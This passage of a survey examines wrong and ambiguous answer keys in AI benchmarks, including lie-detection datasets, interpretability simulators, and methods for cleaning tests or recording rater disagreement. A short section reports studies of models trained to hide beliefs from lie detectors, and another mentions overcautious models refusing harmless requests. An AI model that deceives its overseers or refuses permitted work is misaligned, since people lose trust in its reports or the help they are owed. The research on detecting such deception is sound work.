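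In the Harm Pressure transcripts of Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, the checking model disagreed with the stored answer in 13% of the transcripts labelled "honest" and 34% of those labelled "lying".

Cooney and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the labelling rule could easily produce it. The model is unlikely to change its answer to a clear question it can answer unless the harmful framing leads it to withhold something. When a question has two defensible answers, a small change in wording may be enough to switch the model from one to the other. The rule records either change as a lie.

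Suppose a model gives the stored answer to 1,000 questions under harmless phrasings, and 150 of them have a wrong or ambiguous key. Under the harmful framing, it changes its answer on 10% of the 850 sound questions and 30% of the 150 flawed ones. Of the 130 transcripts labelled "lying", 45 (about 35%) then have a flawed key, compared with 105 (about 12%) of the 870 in which the model kept its answer. These rates are invented, but they are close to the figures in the audit. Part of the real gap could also be due to the checking model, which may make more mistakes on the harder questions where Llama changed its answer.

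A faulty answer key is more likely to make a "lying" label wrong than an "honest" one. A model that gives the same wrong answer under every phrasing is honestly mistaken, so the label "honest" is right even if the key contains that wrong answer. But if a model switches between two defensible answers, the label "lying" is probably wrong.

The formula for apparent sensitivity shows the effect on a lie detector, with "lying" as the positive class. If a detector has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the disputed 34% of "lying" transcripts are all honest, its measured sensitivity is 0.66 × 0.90 + 0.34 × 0.10, or about 63%, while its measured specificity stays at 90%. The detector seems to miss more than a third of all lies, but most of these apparent misses are honest answers that it classified correctly. This is the worst case, because a model can also switch from a wrongly keyed option to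 another option that it believes to be false, which is still an attempt to deceive.

Even in the worst case, label noise of this size cannot explain the scores of the weakest detectors. The average of 63% and 90% is about 76%, well above the 50% expected from guessing, but earlier work on Liars' Bench, the collection that includes Harm Pressure, reported detectors scoring close to 50% in many settings. Cooney and colleagues also trained 13 models to hide something and confirmed from the models' written reasoning that they held the contrary belief. On these models, two existing detectors averaged 52% and 50%. A new probe reached 65%, and a model that read the written reasoning reached 82%, although the researchers had selected the models in a way that favoured this last method.

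The noise also depends on how carefully someone builds the set. Another research group made its own version of the Harm Pressure data, and the same kind of audit flagged only one label as plainly wrong. Cooney and colleagues sided with the original label in that case. The audit still marked 15 questions as possibly ambiguous, so the set had few if any wrong labels but still had questions with more than one plausible answer.

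### Simulators that predict when a feature is active

In automated interpretability, researchers use language models to describe the inner workings of other language models. They usually describe features, which are patterns in a model's activations that may correspond to concepts. They often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the activations as thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. One language model reads texts in which a feature is active and describes the feature, for example as "city names".

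A simulator then tests the description by reading it with a new text and predicting how strongly the feature will be active at each word (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*). The simulation score is the correlation between the predicted and measured activity. A score of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

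The answer key here is a measurement, so it cannot be wrong in the way a truth-value label can, but the description can still be ambiguous. A simulator given the description "city names" and the words "George Washington" has to predict whether a surname that is also a city name counts. Either prediction is consistent with a sensible reading of the description, but only one will match the measurement.

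Some studies skip the simulator and compare a new description with a stored one. The answer key is then generated text, with all the problems of a label by construction. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe features and compared the results with descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalogue. A language model had also written the catalogue's descriptions, and a third model rated how similar each pair of descriptions was.

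The researchers then looked at 100 new descriptions that the judge had scored 0. They attributed the scores as follows:

| Reason for the score of 0 | Share |
|---|---|
| Stored description wrong or unclear | 43.5% |
| Plain error in the new description | 27.7% |
| Feature too rarely active to describe well | 18% |
| Mistake by the judge | 11% |

In one case, the feature was active on phrases like "rather than" and "not". The trained model correctly described it as marking comparisons or contrasts, but the stored description was about technical terms for computation, so the answer got no credit.

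The 27.7% figure understates the trained model's errors, because Li and colleagues also count the rarely active features as errors by the model, though excusable ones, and the two groups together make up about 46%. They also looked only at the lowest scores, where faulty stored descriptions are most likely to be found. However, a separate result supports their view of the key. When they used a simulator to score both sets of descriptions against measured activity, the trained model's descriptions averaged about 0.45, slightly better than the 0.43 for the stored ones it was trained to imitate.

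Measured activity is also an unreliable answer key if the score depends heavily on which texts the simulator is given. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, 2026) selected 100 texts that strongly activated each feature and drew 10 at random, five times. After each draw, a model wrote a new description and a simulator tested it. For one feature, all five descriptions were about algebraic equations, and three had the same wording. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, and the three identical descriptions scored −0.01, 0.25 and 0.73.

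Ambiguous wording cannot explain why identical descriptions score differently. Van der Ben and colleagues attribute the difference to the texts used for scoring, and another of their experiments supports this. They kept the texts fixed, reworded each description three times and calculated how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. That share was 86% and 93% on the two models they studied, but approximately zero across the random draws. The 86% and 93% figures may be somewhat too high because one model did both the rewording and the scoring.

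Chance in the choice of texts probably doesn't explain all of the variation. The average score over all features also varied across the five draws, from −0.12 to 0.52 on one model and from −0.13 to 0.46 on the other. Random choices made separately for each feature should mostly cancel out in an average over more than 150 features. The draws ranked in the same order on both models, which suggests that something about each draw affected all the features at once. Whatever the cause, a single low simulation score is weak evidence that a description is wrong or unclear.

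A feature can also have several acceptable descriptions. One feature in the same study seems to respond to viruses and infections in a broad sense. The describing model produced "Mentions of specific diseases, viruses, bacteria" from ordinary web text and a description of computer viruses from program code. Both scored well with the simulator, at 0.88 and 0.79. If a catalogue stored only the medical description, a judge comparing the two texts could easily mark the computer virus description wrong.

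Other features may have no correct description. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three experts sorted the 16,384 features of one sparse autoencoder, using a classifier to extend their judgements. Depending on the expert, between 43% and 47% of the features were categorised as responding to mixed texts with no coherent pattern. If that is right, almost half the items in a test with one keyed description per feature would have no correct answer.

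The estimate is uncertain because each expert gave a final category to only about 100 features by hand, and the classifier's labels were often wrong. The experts found no coherent pattern in 18–24% of the features they judged themselves. Those features aren't a fair sample either, because the software picked many of them for being hard to classify. Agreement between the experts was moderate to substantial, with kappas from 0.48 to 0.66. They differed mainly on whether a feature had a good description or no pattern to describe.

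### Simulators that predict another model's answers

In counterfactual simulation, a simulator uses a model's explanation of one answer to predict the model's answer to a related question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a language model generates the related question, for example by changing "most" to "least" or by replacing a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. The model under study then answers that question, and its answer goes into the answer key.

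An ambiguous question makes the model's answer hard to predict from its explanation, even though the answer key records that answer accurately. Suppose a model says that it is wrong to read a friend's diary because the diary is private. The generated question is "Is it wrong to read a friend's letter?", and the model answers no, taking this to mean a letter that the friend has sent. A simulator that takes it to mean a letter belonging to the friend will predict yes, and the test counts this prediction as an error. The explanation then looks unfaithful, although it may be an accurate account of the first answer.

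If 20 of 100 generated questions have two readings, and the explanation gives no clue to which one the model's answer will follow, even an otherwise perfect simulator will get about 90 right. Repeating the questions may not reveal the problem because the researchers mainly use greedy decoding, which always takes the model's most likely next word and so tends to produce the same answer each time. A slight rewording of the question might change that answer.

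The study also keeps only the generated questions on which the simulator and the model under study disagree about the correct answer. This filter is useful because if the two always agreed, the simulator could predict the model's answers by answering the questions itself, and its score would not measure the explanation. But two models are also more likely to disagree when a question has two readings. If 10% of the generated questions are ambiguous, and the models disagree on half of those but only a tenth of the clear ones, about 36% of the questions kept are ambiguous.

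In a second version of the test, the researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion, and check whether the model's reasoning reveals the hint's influence. They restrict every question to two options so that any change of answer is either towards the hint or away from it. With four options, a model might move from A to C after a hint that favours B, and it would be unclear whether the hint had influenced it. The restriction does not fix questions that are themselves unclear.

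Training models to give more faithful explanations raised the simulator's accuracy by 35 points on the tests with hints but by only 2 points on the generated questions. Ambiguous questions may account for some of that difference. The tests with hints are also much easier, because the explanation only has to mention that the hint affected the answer. To predict answers to new questions, an explanation has to describe how the model reasons about the whole subject.

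## The view that ambiguous items should be repaired or removed

The most direct remedy is to correct any wrong answer key and rewrite or remove any item that has no single answer. Supporters of this approach think a test should contain only items whose answer is settled. Their main worry is that flawed items hide real failures.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) make this case in detail in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* In the typical life cycle they describe, researchers build a difficult test, models improve until their scores level off at around 90–95%, and people assume that the remaining errors come from flaws in the test and move on to a harder one. Nobody then finds out whether the models have become reliable at the original task. A hospital or a law firm may care a great deal whether a model makes a simple mistake in 2 cases out of 1,000 or in 20.

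Flawed items can hide a tenfold difference in error rates. In a test of 1,000 items, 50 of them flawed, two models might each be marked wrong on half of the flawed items. If one model also gets 0.2% of the sound items wrong and the other gets 2% wrong, their totals are 27 and 44 errors, for scores of 97.3% and 95.6%. Removing the flawed items leaves 2 and 19 errors, which makes it clear that the second model is about ten times as error-prone.

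Vendrow and colleagues call a test "platinum" if it has been cleaned carefully enough that a perfect score is possible and every error comes from the model. They made platinum versions of fifteen older tests and found that some errors were real model failures rather than label noise. In one question, someone without a spoon stirs coffee with a pen, and "it got full of ink". Most of the models they tested answered that "it" was the pen. A tester who blamed every remaining error on the test would have missed this failure. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may well do better.

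### From photographs to platinum tests

Earlier research on label noise concentrated on training data. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) examined the test sets of ten popular image, text and audio datasets. It estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, with about 6% wrong in ImageNet and 10% in QuickDraw, a collection of doodles.

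They chose which labels to check with a method called confident learning. A classifier gives each item a probability for every label, without having trained on that item. By comparing these probabilities with the stored labels, the method estimates how many items of each class carry the label of another class, and so how many errors there are. It then selects that many items, starting with those where the stored label's probability is furthest below that of another label. A photograph labelled "tiger" to which the classifier gives 5% for "tiger" and 90% for "cheetah" would be near the top of the list.

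For ImageNet, the method selected 5,440 of 50,000 images. Five crowd workers reviewed each one, and Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as an error if fewer than three workers accepted it. They found 2,916 errors this way. The workers agreed on a replacement label for 1,428 of these. For the other 1,488, the workers decided that both suggested labels applied, decided that neither did, or reached no majority. Northcutt and colleagues left those images out of the corrected test because they saw no clear way to score them.

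Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, applied the idea to MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Fourteen experts reviewed 100 random questions from each subject, or 5,700 in all. They first checked whether the question and the options were clear, then whether exactly one option was correct, and finally whether that option matched the stored answer. This order helps to separate unclear questions from wrong stored answers. The resulting dataset, MMLU-Redux, records the faults but did not at first replace the stored answers.

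Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contain an error, but the rate varies widely by subject. In Virology it was 57%, and the most common fault was a wrong answer key. The law and accounting questions often depend on American rules that aren't stated. This type of ambiguity was especially difficult to catch because a reviewer who assumes the same rules will see nothing wrong.

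The platinum tests followed in 2025. In the fourteen text-only tests, Vendrow and colleagues removed 310 of 3,062 questions and corrected the answers to 26. They removed so many because a badly written question often has no simple fix. For example, correcting the answer key would not fix "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which a crowd worker produced by changing "is" to "isn't" in an older question so that the accompanying text would not answer it.

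Other test makers mostly repair items rather than remove them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) documents a revision of a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI corrected 123 problems and removed 5 in the first three tiers, and corrected 12 and removed 7 in the hardest tier. An expert can usually recover the intended answer to a mathematics problem, but the Bahrain question never had an intended answer.

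Ambiguous items are unusually easy to remove from machine-generated tests, because the generator can write replacements. But if the instruction stays the same, the replacements will probably have the same faults at the same rate, so someone has to check them too.

### Finding the flawed items

Reading every item is the most thorough method, but it is slow, so most test makers use the answers of several models to choose which items people should read.

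The simplest way to find faulty items is to read every item that at least one strong model gets wrong, as Vendrow and colleagues did. Strong models' answers should often differ from a wrong key, and from each other when an item is unclear.

Another rule also considers how confident the models are. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, studied four datasets whose labels record whether a text is factually consistent with a source. They gave every item to four language models with four prompts and averaged the probabilities. When the combined answer differed from the stored label, two of the researchers judged the item without seeing either label, and discussed it if they disagreed. The last column of the table divides the third column by the second.

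| Dataset | Models disagree with key | Key wrong | Share of disagreements due to key |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact-checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

In three of the four datasets, when the models disagreed with the key, the models were wrong more often, so disagreement alone is a poor reason to change a label. But when the models' confidence exceeded 95%, over two-thirds of the disagreements were errors in the key. Nahum and colleagues report that models scored up to 15% higher on the corrected labels, but they reviewed only the disagreements, so the combined model's score could not have fallen.

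### Items that strong models get wrong

A test maker can check an item's stored answer against the answers of many models. If weak models match the stored answer and strong ones don't, the stored answer is probably wrong.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, derive this from an assumption that most testers make without stating it, which is that a model's average score is an adequate summary of its answers. If that is true, and answers to different items are independent once ability is taken into account, then the chance of a correct answer has a simple form known as the Rasch model:

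P(correct) = σ(θ − z)

Here θ is the model's ability, z is the item's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which rises from 0 to 1. Greater ability raises the chance of success on every item, so models that succeed on one item should tend to succeed on the others. No two items should therefore be negatively correlated, and every item should correlate positively with the total score.

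Truong and colleagues compute three statistics for each item: its average correlation with the other items, a related measure of how far those associations exceed chance, and its correlation with the total score. An expert then reviews items with unusually low or negative values. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine tests. On the test where the method worked best, 84% of those items were flawed.

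The method can fail if a test measures more than one ability. A safety test might mix harmful requests, which a model should refuse, with harmless ones that sound alarming. An overcautious model does well on the first kind and badly on the second, so valid items of the two kinds can correlate negatively. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the usefulness of their statistics depends on whether the assumption holds.

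Land and Bikel use a more flexible curve from item response theory, a branch of statistics that psychologists developed for human exams. Their audit of seven benchmarks fits a four-parameter curve to each item, using the answers of 114 models:

P(matches key) = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the item's difficulty.
- a sets how sharply the curve changes with ability.
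- c is the floor, the chance that a very weak model matches the key.
- d is the ceiling, the chance that an arbitrarily strong model does.

A sound item should have a ceiling near 1, even if it is difficult. A low ceiling means that even the best models tend to give an answer that differs from the stored one.

Reading the fitted ceiling directly turned out to have two problems. Most items ended up almost exactly at 0 or 1, which made it hard to rank them by suspicion. The fit could also settle on a misleading value, as it did for one mislabelled item whose ceiling came out at 0.73. Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once with it fixed at 0, and compare the two:

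Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

Each ℓ is the average log-likelihood, a measure of how well the curve predicts the models' answers. A positive Δℓ means the answers look more like those to an item that better models get "wrong" more often than weaker ones do.

For a two-option item with a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.5, a weak model with ability −2 has about a 50% chance of matching the key whether the ceiling is 1 or 0. A strong model with ability 2 has a 99% chance if the ceiling is 1 and a 1% chance if it is 0. Strong models' answers therefore show which curve fits the item. A hard item with the right key can still pass even if most models fail it, because the strongest ones start to answer it correctly.

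The comparison flagged 874 items. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were mislabelled, not counting subjective items. Across all 874, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. A much simpler rule, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5% on its own top 200. Most of the information therefore comes from strong models' disagreement with the key, and the curve improves the results modestly.

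These percentages need some caution because the reference standard was another model, GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models to decide whether each label was correct. If strong models share a mistake about an item, the curve will flag the item and GPT-5.4 may well confirm the flag.

Land and Bikel also read flagged items by hand and found three patterns. In the most common, the label follows from a rule for constructing the item rather than from the quality of the answer. In one benchmark, for example, the response marked as better is deliberately brief, while the one marked as worse is detailed but has an inserted flaw. The brief response can say so little that the flawed one is still more useful. In the second pattern, a test inherits errors from an older test whose answers nobody rechecked. In the third, an item has no single best answer, for instance because two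 options are duplicates or the answer depends on a convention. Items of this third kind mostly appear lower down the list, so an auditor who stops after the top 200 will correct many wrong keys but leave many ambiguous items in place.

### Using model judges to choose what people read

Seo and colleagues built their cleaned test, ClearFacts, with a longer series of filters. They first had a language model discard statements that nobody could check, such as "This is not considered overpopulation", where nothing indicates what "this" refers to. This step removed about 42% of the statements.

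The filters then reduced the remaining 1,749 statements to 344 for people to read. A statement passed only if at least one of four models rejected its stored label, which happened for about 40% of the statements, and three model judges found that model's reasoning complete, coherent and faithful to the evidence. At about four minutes per statement, one person could read the 344 in 23 hours, compared with 117 hours for all 1,749.

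Two readers examined each of the 344. They counted an item as ambiguous if they disagreed about the model's reasoning or if either of them saw anything debatable. Otherwise, they counted the label as wrong if they both accepted the reasoning, and the model as wrong if they both rejected it. By this standard, at least 9.1% of the 1,749 statements were ambiguous and 6.6% were mislabelled.

The standard is broad enough to include a case where the statement mentioned the "Red Devils" and the document mentioned "United". Both are nicknames for Manchester United, so a reader who follows football would call the statement supported, but another reader might not. The readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the statements, and they revised some of their verdicts after a second look. The 9.1% figure might have been noticeably different with other readers.

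### Putting a bound on the errors that remain

A cleaned test is more useful if its makers can say how many errors are left. They can estimate this by checking a random sample after cleaning, as long as the sample includes items that no filter flagged.

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) gives such an estimate for FIBS, a set of 163,016 transcripts for training lie detectors. FIBS is training data, not a test, but its makers faced the same labelling problem. They reduced it by choosing falsehoods that a reader can identify from the transcript, so the label does not depend on what a particular model believes. Most are statements that contradict something already established in the conversation. For example, an assistant gives a wrong answer and then says "Yes" when the user asks whether it answered accurately.

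Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong after filtering with model judges (95% interval 0.57% to 0.99%). They used the judgement of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, as the reference standard, so the figure is strictly a rate of disagreement with that model. If Claude Fable 5 shares a misreading with the models that made or filtered the transcripts, the true error rate is higher.

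Wrong labels can also be concentrated in one part of a set even when the overall rate is low. FIBS has 28 families of transcripts, each with its own source or method of construction, and 0.74% of the whole set is about 1,200 transcripts. If all of those were in one family of average size, about a fifth of that family's labels would be wrong. A separate bound for each family rules this out.

Bounding a family's error rate takes little checking. If 5% of a family's labels were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 59 transcripts would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A test maker who checks 59 and finds no errors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the family's error rate is below 5%. To allow for one error, the sample has to be 93. If no errors turn up, checking 28 families takes 1,652 transcripts, or about 1% of FIBS. The test maker should fix the sample size in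 advance, because someone who keeps sampling until the result looks good enough will sometimes succeed by luck.

### What cleaning does to scores and rankings

Cleaning a test can remove most of a model's apparent errors or almost none. The table shows the average number of errors per model on five of the tests that Vendrow and colleagues cleaned.

| Test | Errors before | Errors after | Share due to the test |
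|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (reading) | 26.4 | 2.3 | 91% |
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic problems) | 18.8 | 4.3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 10.1 | 5.2 | 48% |
| MMLU high school mathematics | 20.5 | 19.5 | 5% |
| Navigate (following directions) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 0% |

A program generated Navigate's questions, and the review found no flaws in them. A fixed program that computes both the question and the answer is much less likely to produce an unclear item than a language model given a general instruction. The high school mathematics questions had few flaws and were still difficult for the models.

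For rankings, the size of the error rate is only part of the story. If q is the share of flawed items, the gap between two systems is:

measured gap = (1 − q) × gap on sound items + q × gap on flawed items

Removing flawed items can reverse the order of two systems only if their scores on the sound items differ by less than q/(1 − q), where q is the fraction of items that are flawed. This limit comes from the extreme case where one system gets credit for every flawed item and the other for none. It is about 3 percentage points when 3% of items are flawed and about 10 points when 9% are. If more than half are flawed, removing them can reverse any order.

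GSM8K is the most striking case. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranked third lowest before the test was revised and second highest afterwards. Human reviewers had marked 88 of the 997 questions in the paper's data as invalid. Modern models all score well on GSM8K, so a few dozen bad questions can easily change their ranking.

It is less clear how much of DeepSeek-R1's rise was due to ambiguity. A summary of the work by Stanford AI Lab describes a review of the first 100 questions that used results from HELM, a public leaderboard. About 30 were invalid, but 93% of those were invalid because of grading faults, such as rejecting "$4.00" because the key was "4". Only about one question was ambiguous, and about one had a wrong key. A model that writes its answers in an unexpected format can lose many marks this way on clear questions.

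MMLU's rankings also moved, though some of the changes look larger than they are. In Virology, Gema and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to 1st when they counted only sound questions. But the 16th place appears to be from the whole HELM leaderboard, while the 1st place is among ten models. Llama was originally eighth among those ten. On the 43 sound questions, it tied for first with three others at 93%, and the lowest of the ten scored 86%, a difference of only three questions.

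In the same comparison, GPT-4's score in Human Sexuality fell from 0.91 to 0.43, which cleaning cannot explain. Removing questions could cause that drop only if more than four-fifths of them were removed and GPT-4 had answered nearly all of those correctly. Something else must have differed between the two sets of results, possibly how often the model refused to answer or how the grader read its responses.

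In ClearFacts, MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, and the other eight models kept the same order among themselves. On the ambiguous statements, MiniCheck had scored 30.9 out of 100 by the original labels, while the three models that overtook it had scored between 8.7 and 11.1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also scored relatively high on those statements, at 26.7, but it was far enough ahead on the clear ones to stay first.

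Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet and 13 on CIFAR-10, and found that correcting the labels left both rankings largely unchanged. Only 2.9% of the images in the corrected ImageNet test had an agreed replacement label, and the models ranged from small, older ones to much larger ones, so many of the gaps between models were too wide for so few images to change the order.

On the mislabelled images alone, however, correcting the labels moved NASNet, a large model, from first to 29th among the same models, and the smaller ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues then simulated noisier tests by removing correctly labelled images at random. When mislabelled images reached about 9% of the test, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 when scored on the corrected labels.

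"Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks" suggests that large models learn the systematic mistakes in the labels. That may be right, but the way the images were chosen probably exaggerates the effect. Confident learning used ResNet-50's predictions, and an image got a corrected label only if people agreed with the method's proposed alternative. ResNet-50 and similar models were therefore likely to be right on these images, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 did take the first two places on the corrected labels.

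### Objections to cleaning

One objection is that cleaning makes a test easier than real use. People ask whether they can keep a skunk as a pet and don't name a country, and a good assistant has to deal with that. Cleaning can also remove a large share of a test. Vendrow and colleagues removed 352 of 600 questions from a test about images, where a typical problem was a question about a baby's socks when the picture did not show its feet. The mix of items can change too. ClearFacts had about as many supported statements as unsupported ones before its revision, but 897 supported and 693 unsupported afterwards.

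Supporters can reply that an ambiguous item with a single stored answer rewards choosing the same reading as the person who wrote the key, not handling ambiguity well. A test of that skill would need a different scoring rule, such as one that rewards asking which country the user means. The reply is persuasive as long as test makers report how much they removed, because a score of 95% on the cleaned image test covers only 41% of the original questions.

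A second objection is that the filters favour items on which models agree. If every model's answer matches a wrong key, or matches the answer the writer intended for an ambiguous item, the filters don't flag the item. Vendrow and colleagues say their count of flawed questions is a lower bound for this reason. Land and Bikel had to leave 1,685 items out of their curve-fitting because every generative model gave the same answer. This is a particular risk for machine-generated tests, because the checking models may interpret an item the same way the generator did.

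Northcutt and colleagues measured how much their own filter, confident learning, missed. Experts spent about a minute reviewing each of about 1,900 ImageNet images, roughly half of which the filter had flagged.

| Experts' verdict | Flagged images | Unflagged images |
|---|---|---|
| Another label is correct | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Both labels apply | 13.1% | 9.1% |
| Neither label applies | 10.6% | 3.7% |
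| Any error | 41.4% | 16.0% |

Since most images were unflagged, the 16% implies that ImageNet's true error rate is close to 20%, not 6%. The filter was much better at finding wrong labels than at finding ambiguous images. Clear mistakes were more than five times as common among flagged images as among unflagged ones, but images to which both labels applied were only 1.4 times as common. A test maker who relies on such a filter could remove most of the wrong keys and still leave most of the ambiguous items in the test.

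Test makers can best answer this objection by adding a random sample of unflagged items to the reading list. They can also exclude the models that chose the items from the final comparison, as Seo and colleagues did with their four models. This prevents those models from benefiting directly, although similar models may still have an advantage.

A third objection is that a flagged item may simply be hard. About half of the items that confident learning flagged across the ten collections had acceptable labels. One was a close-up of part of an old sewing machine, and another was a view of a runway from an aeroplane's cockpit, correctly labelled "airplane". Removing such items would make a test easier and make models look more reliable than they are.

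Land and Bikel's comparison of ceilings can distinguish ordinary hard items from items with wrong keys, because stronger models do better on a hard item with the right key. It is less useful for trick questions, such as a famous riddle with one detail changed so that the usual answer is wrong. Stronger models may be more likely to repeat the answer they memorized, which produces the same falling curve as a wrong key. Land and Bikel acknowledge that an item even the best models get wrong can also have a low ceiling.

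For this reason, most supporters of cleaning read a flagged item before deciding whether to delete it. Most models got the question about the pen and the coffee wrong, for example, so a rule that deleted whatever most models miss would have removed it. Vendrow and colleagues read the question, saw that it had only one sensible answer, and kept it.

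## The view that disagreement belongs in the answer key

Cleaning a test usually means removing items that competent people disagree on. Other researchers would keep those items and change what the answer key records. They argue that if six of ten careful readers call a statement true and four call it false, a key that lists only "true" misdescribes the item, however carefully someone chose the label.

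The argument is strongest for tests of contested judgements. A test maker who wants to know whether a model recognises insults can't drop every remark that offends some people and not others, because such remarks are a large part of the subject. Rewriting items doesn't always help either. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of "harmful", which could mean physical, emotional or reputational harm. A test maker can specify emotional harm, but how much distress counts will still be vague.

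### Disagreement as information

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, made an early and forceful case for this view. They asked people to label the relation between two terms in a medical sentence. One sentence linked gadolinium agents, given to patients with kidney failure, to signs of a disease. Some people labelled the relation "cause" and others "side effect", and both labels fit. Everyone chose "treats" for a sentence that named antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. An answer key with one label per sentence would make the two sentences look equally clear.

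Their alternative, which they call crowd truth, is to store how many people chose each answer. For one sentence in their data, all 13 choices were "symptom". For another, people chose "cause" four times, "associated with" three times and "other" four times.

Aroyo and Welty also distrust the usual fix for disagreement, longer guidelines, because these can raise agreement by forcing people to choose labels they don't believe. One set told labellers to treat geographic relations as static, so they had to label a sentence about Monica Lewinsky coming somewhere to escape the chaos in the nation's capital as locating her in the capital.

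They go on to claim that truth outside mathematics is entirely relative, which is a much stronger claim than they need for their argument. Hydrogen's atomic number doesn't depend on what a crowd thinks, but the meaning of "vegetable" in an ordinary sentence depends on how people use the word, so a crowd's answers are decent evidence of it.

Disagreement could also come from carelessness, in which case more raters should reveal a single answer. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*. They showed 50 people pairs of sentences and asked how likely the second was to be true if the first was. After they removed unreliable raters, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each. If a pair has one right answer and raters miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single peak. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted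 both a single bell curve and a mixture of several, then checked which better predicted ten held-out ratings.

The ratings for most pairs formed a single peak. For about 20% of pairs, though, a second peak held more than a fifth of the weight. Where the mixture model used extra peaks, it generally predicted the held-out ratings better than a single peak did. New raters split along the same lines as the old ones. On one pair, for example, people disagreed about whether swatting something means hitting it forcefully.

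In a separate experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski call the experiment exploratory, and some of the rise may be noise because longer texts are more tiring to read. But the evidence for separate humps in the ratings was also stronger with sentences than with single words, which tiredness would not easily explain. Naming a country settles the claim about pet skunks, but added detail can also give readers something new to disagree about.

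Plank (2022) named the phenomenon "human label variation" in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*. In keynote slides, Plank defines it as plausible variation in labels, as opposed to labelling errors, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the views can't all be right. Basile, Fell and colleagues, in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, applied the idea to scoring, which still mostly relied on a single "ground truth". Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers from seven research venues and called that reliance a "positivistic fallacy".

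Some newer evidence comes from language models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human coders, using data from 14 studies. The models agreed with a held-out human much less often on texts that divided the other humans, and they also disagreed more with each other on those texts. Since models don't get bored, this suggests that the cause is often in the text or the instructions rather than in the individual rater. It doesn't establish that such texts have two right answers, because a hard text with one right answer could produce the same pattern.

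### One forced answer or every acceptable answer

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) turns the idea into a definition of a correct answer. It calls a task indeterminate if some of its items have more than one correct response, which can happen when the instructions are ambiguous or vague.

Their example asks whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American might say no, because Cheeseheads are fans of the Green Bay Packers, a football team. A Dutch reader might know the word as a slur from the Second World War and say yes. Guerdan and colleagues call the set of answers that are correct on at least one reasonable interpretation the valid response set, which here contains both "yes" and "no". They then define a system's true performance as the probability that its answer is in that set:

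true performance = P(answer ∈ valid response set)

The usual score is P(answer = stored label). If the stored label is one of the valid answers, this score can't be higher than a score that accepts any valid answer. In a simulation by Guerdan and colleagues, the gap between the two grew with the share of indeterminate items. That result follows almost directly from the definition of the second score, so it illustrates the definition but doesn't show that it is the right one.

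Finding the valid response set for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues also propose bounds. In the running example, 500 items are labelled true, 50 of them are ambiguous, and a classifier matches the key on 434. If a tester knows only how many items are ambiguous, anywhere from 0 to 50 of the 66 mismatches could fall on them, so true performance lies between 86.8% and 96.8%. If the tester also knows which items are ambiguous and finds 48 of the mismatches among them, true performance is 482/500, or 96.4%. Guerdan and colleagues suggest using low agreement among raters to identify ambiguous items, though this will also catch some that are merely difficult.

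When raters can choose only one answer, their votes are a poor guide to which answers they consider acceptable. Suppose ten raters judge "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable", and six choose "true" and four "false". The six may know only the botanical sense while the four think only of cooking, or all ten may see both readings and pick one because they have to. Letting raters tick every reasonable answer would distinguish these cases. The first group would give six ticks for "true" and four for "false", while the second would give ten for each.

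### Scoring a six-to-four split

The scoring rule determines how much credit a system gets for answering "false" to the tomato statement. Let p(y) be the share of raters who chose label y, and q(y) the probability that the system gives that label.

- **Majority:** 1 if the answer is the label with the highest p(y), otherwise 0.
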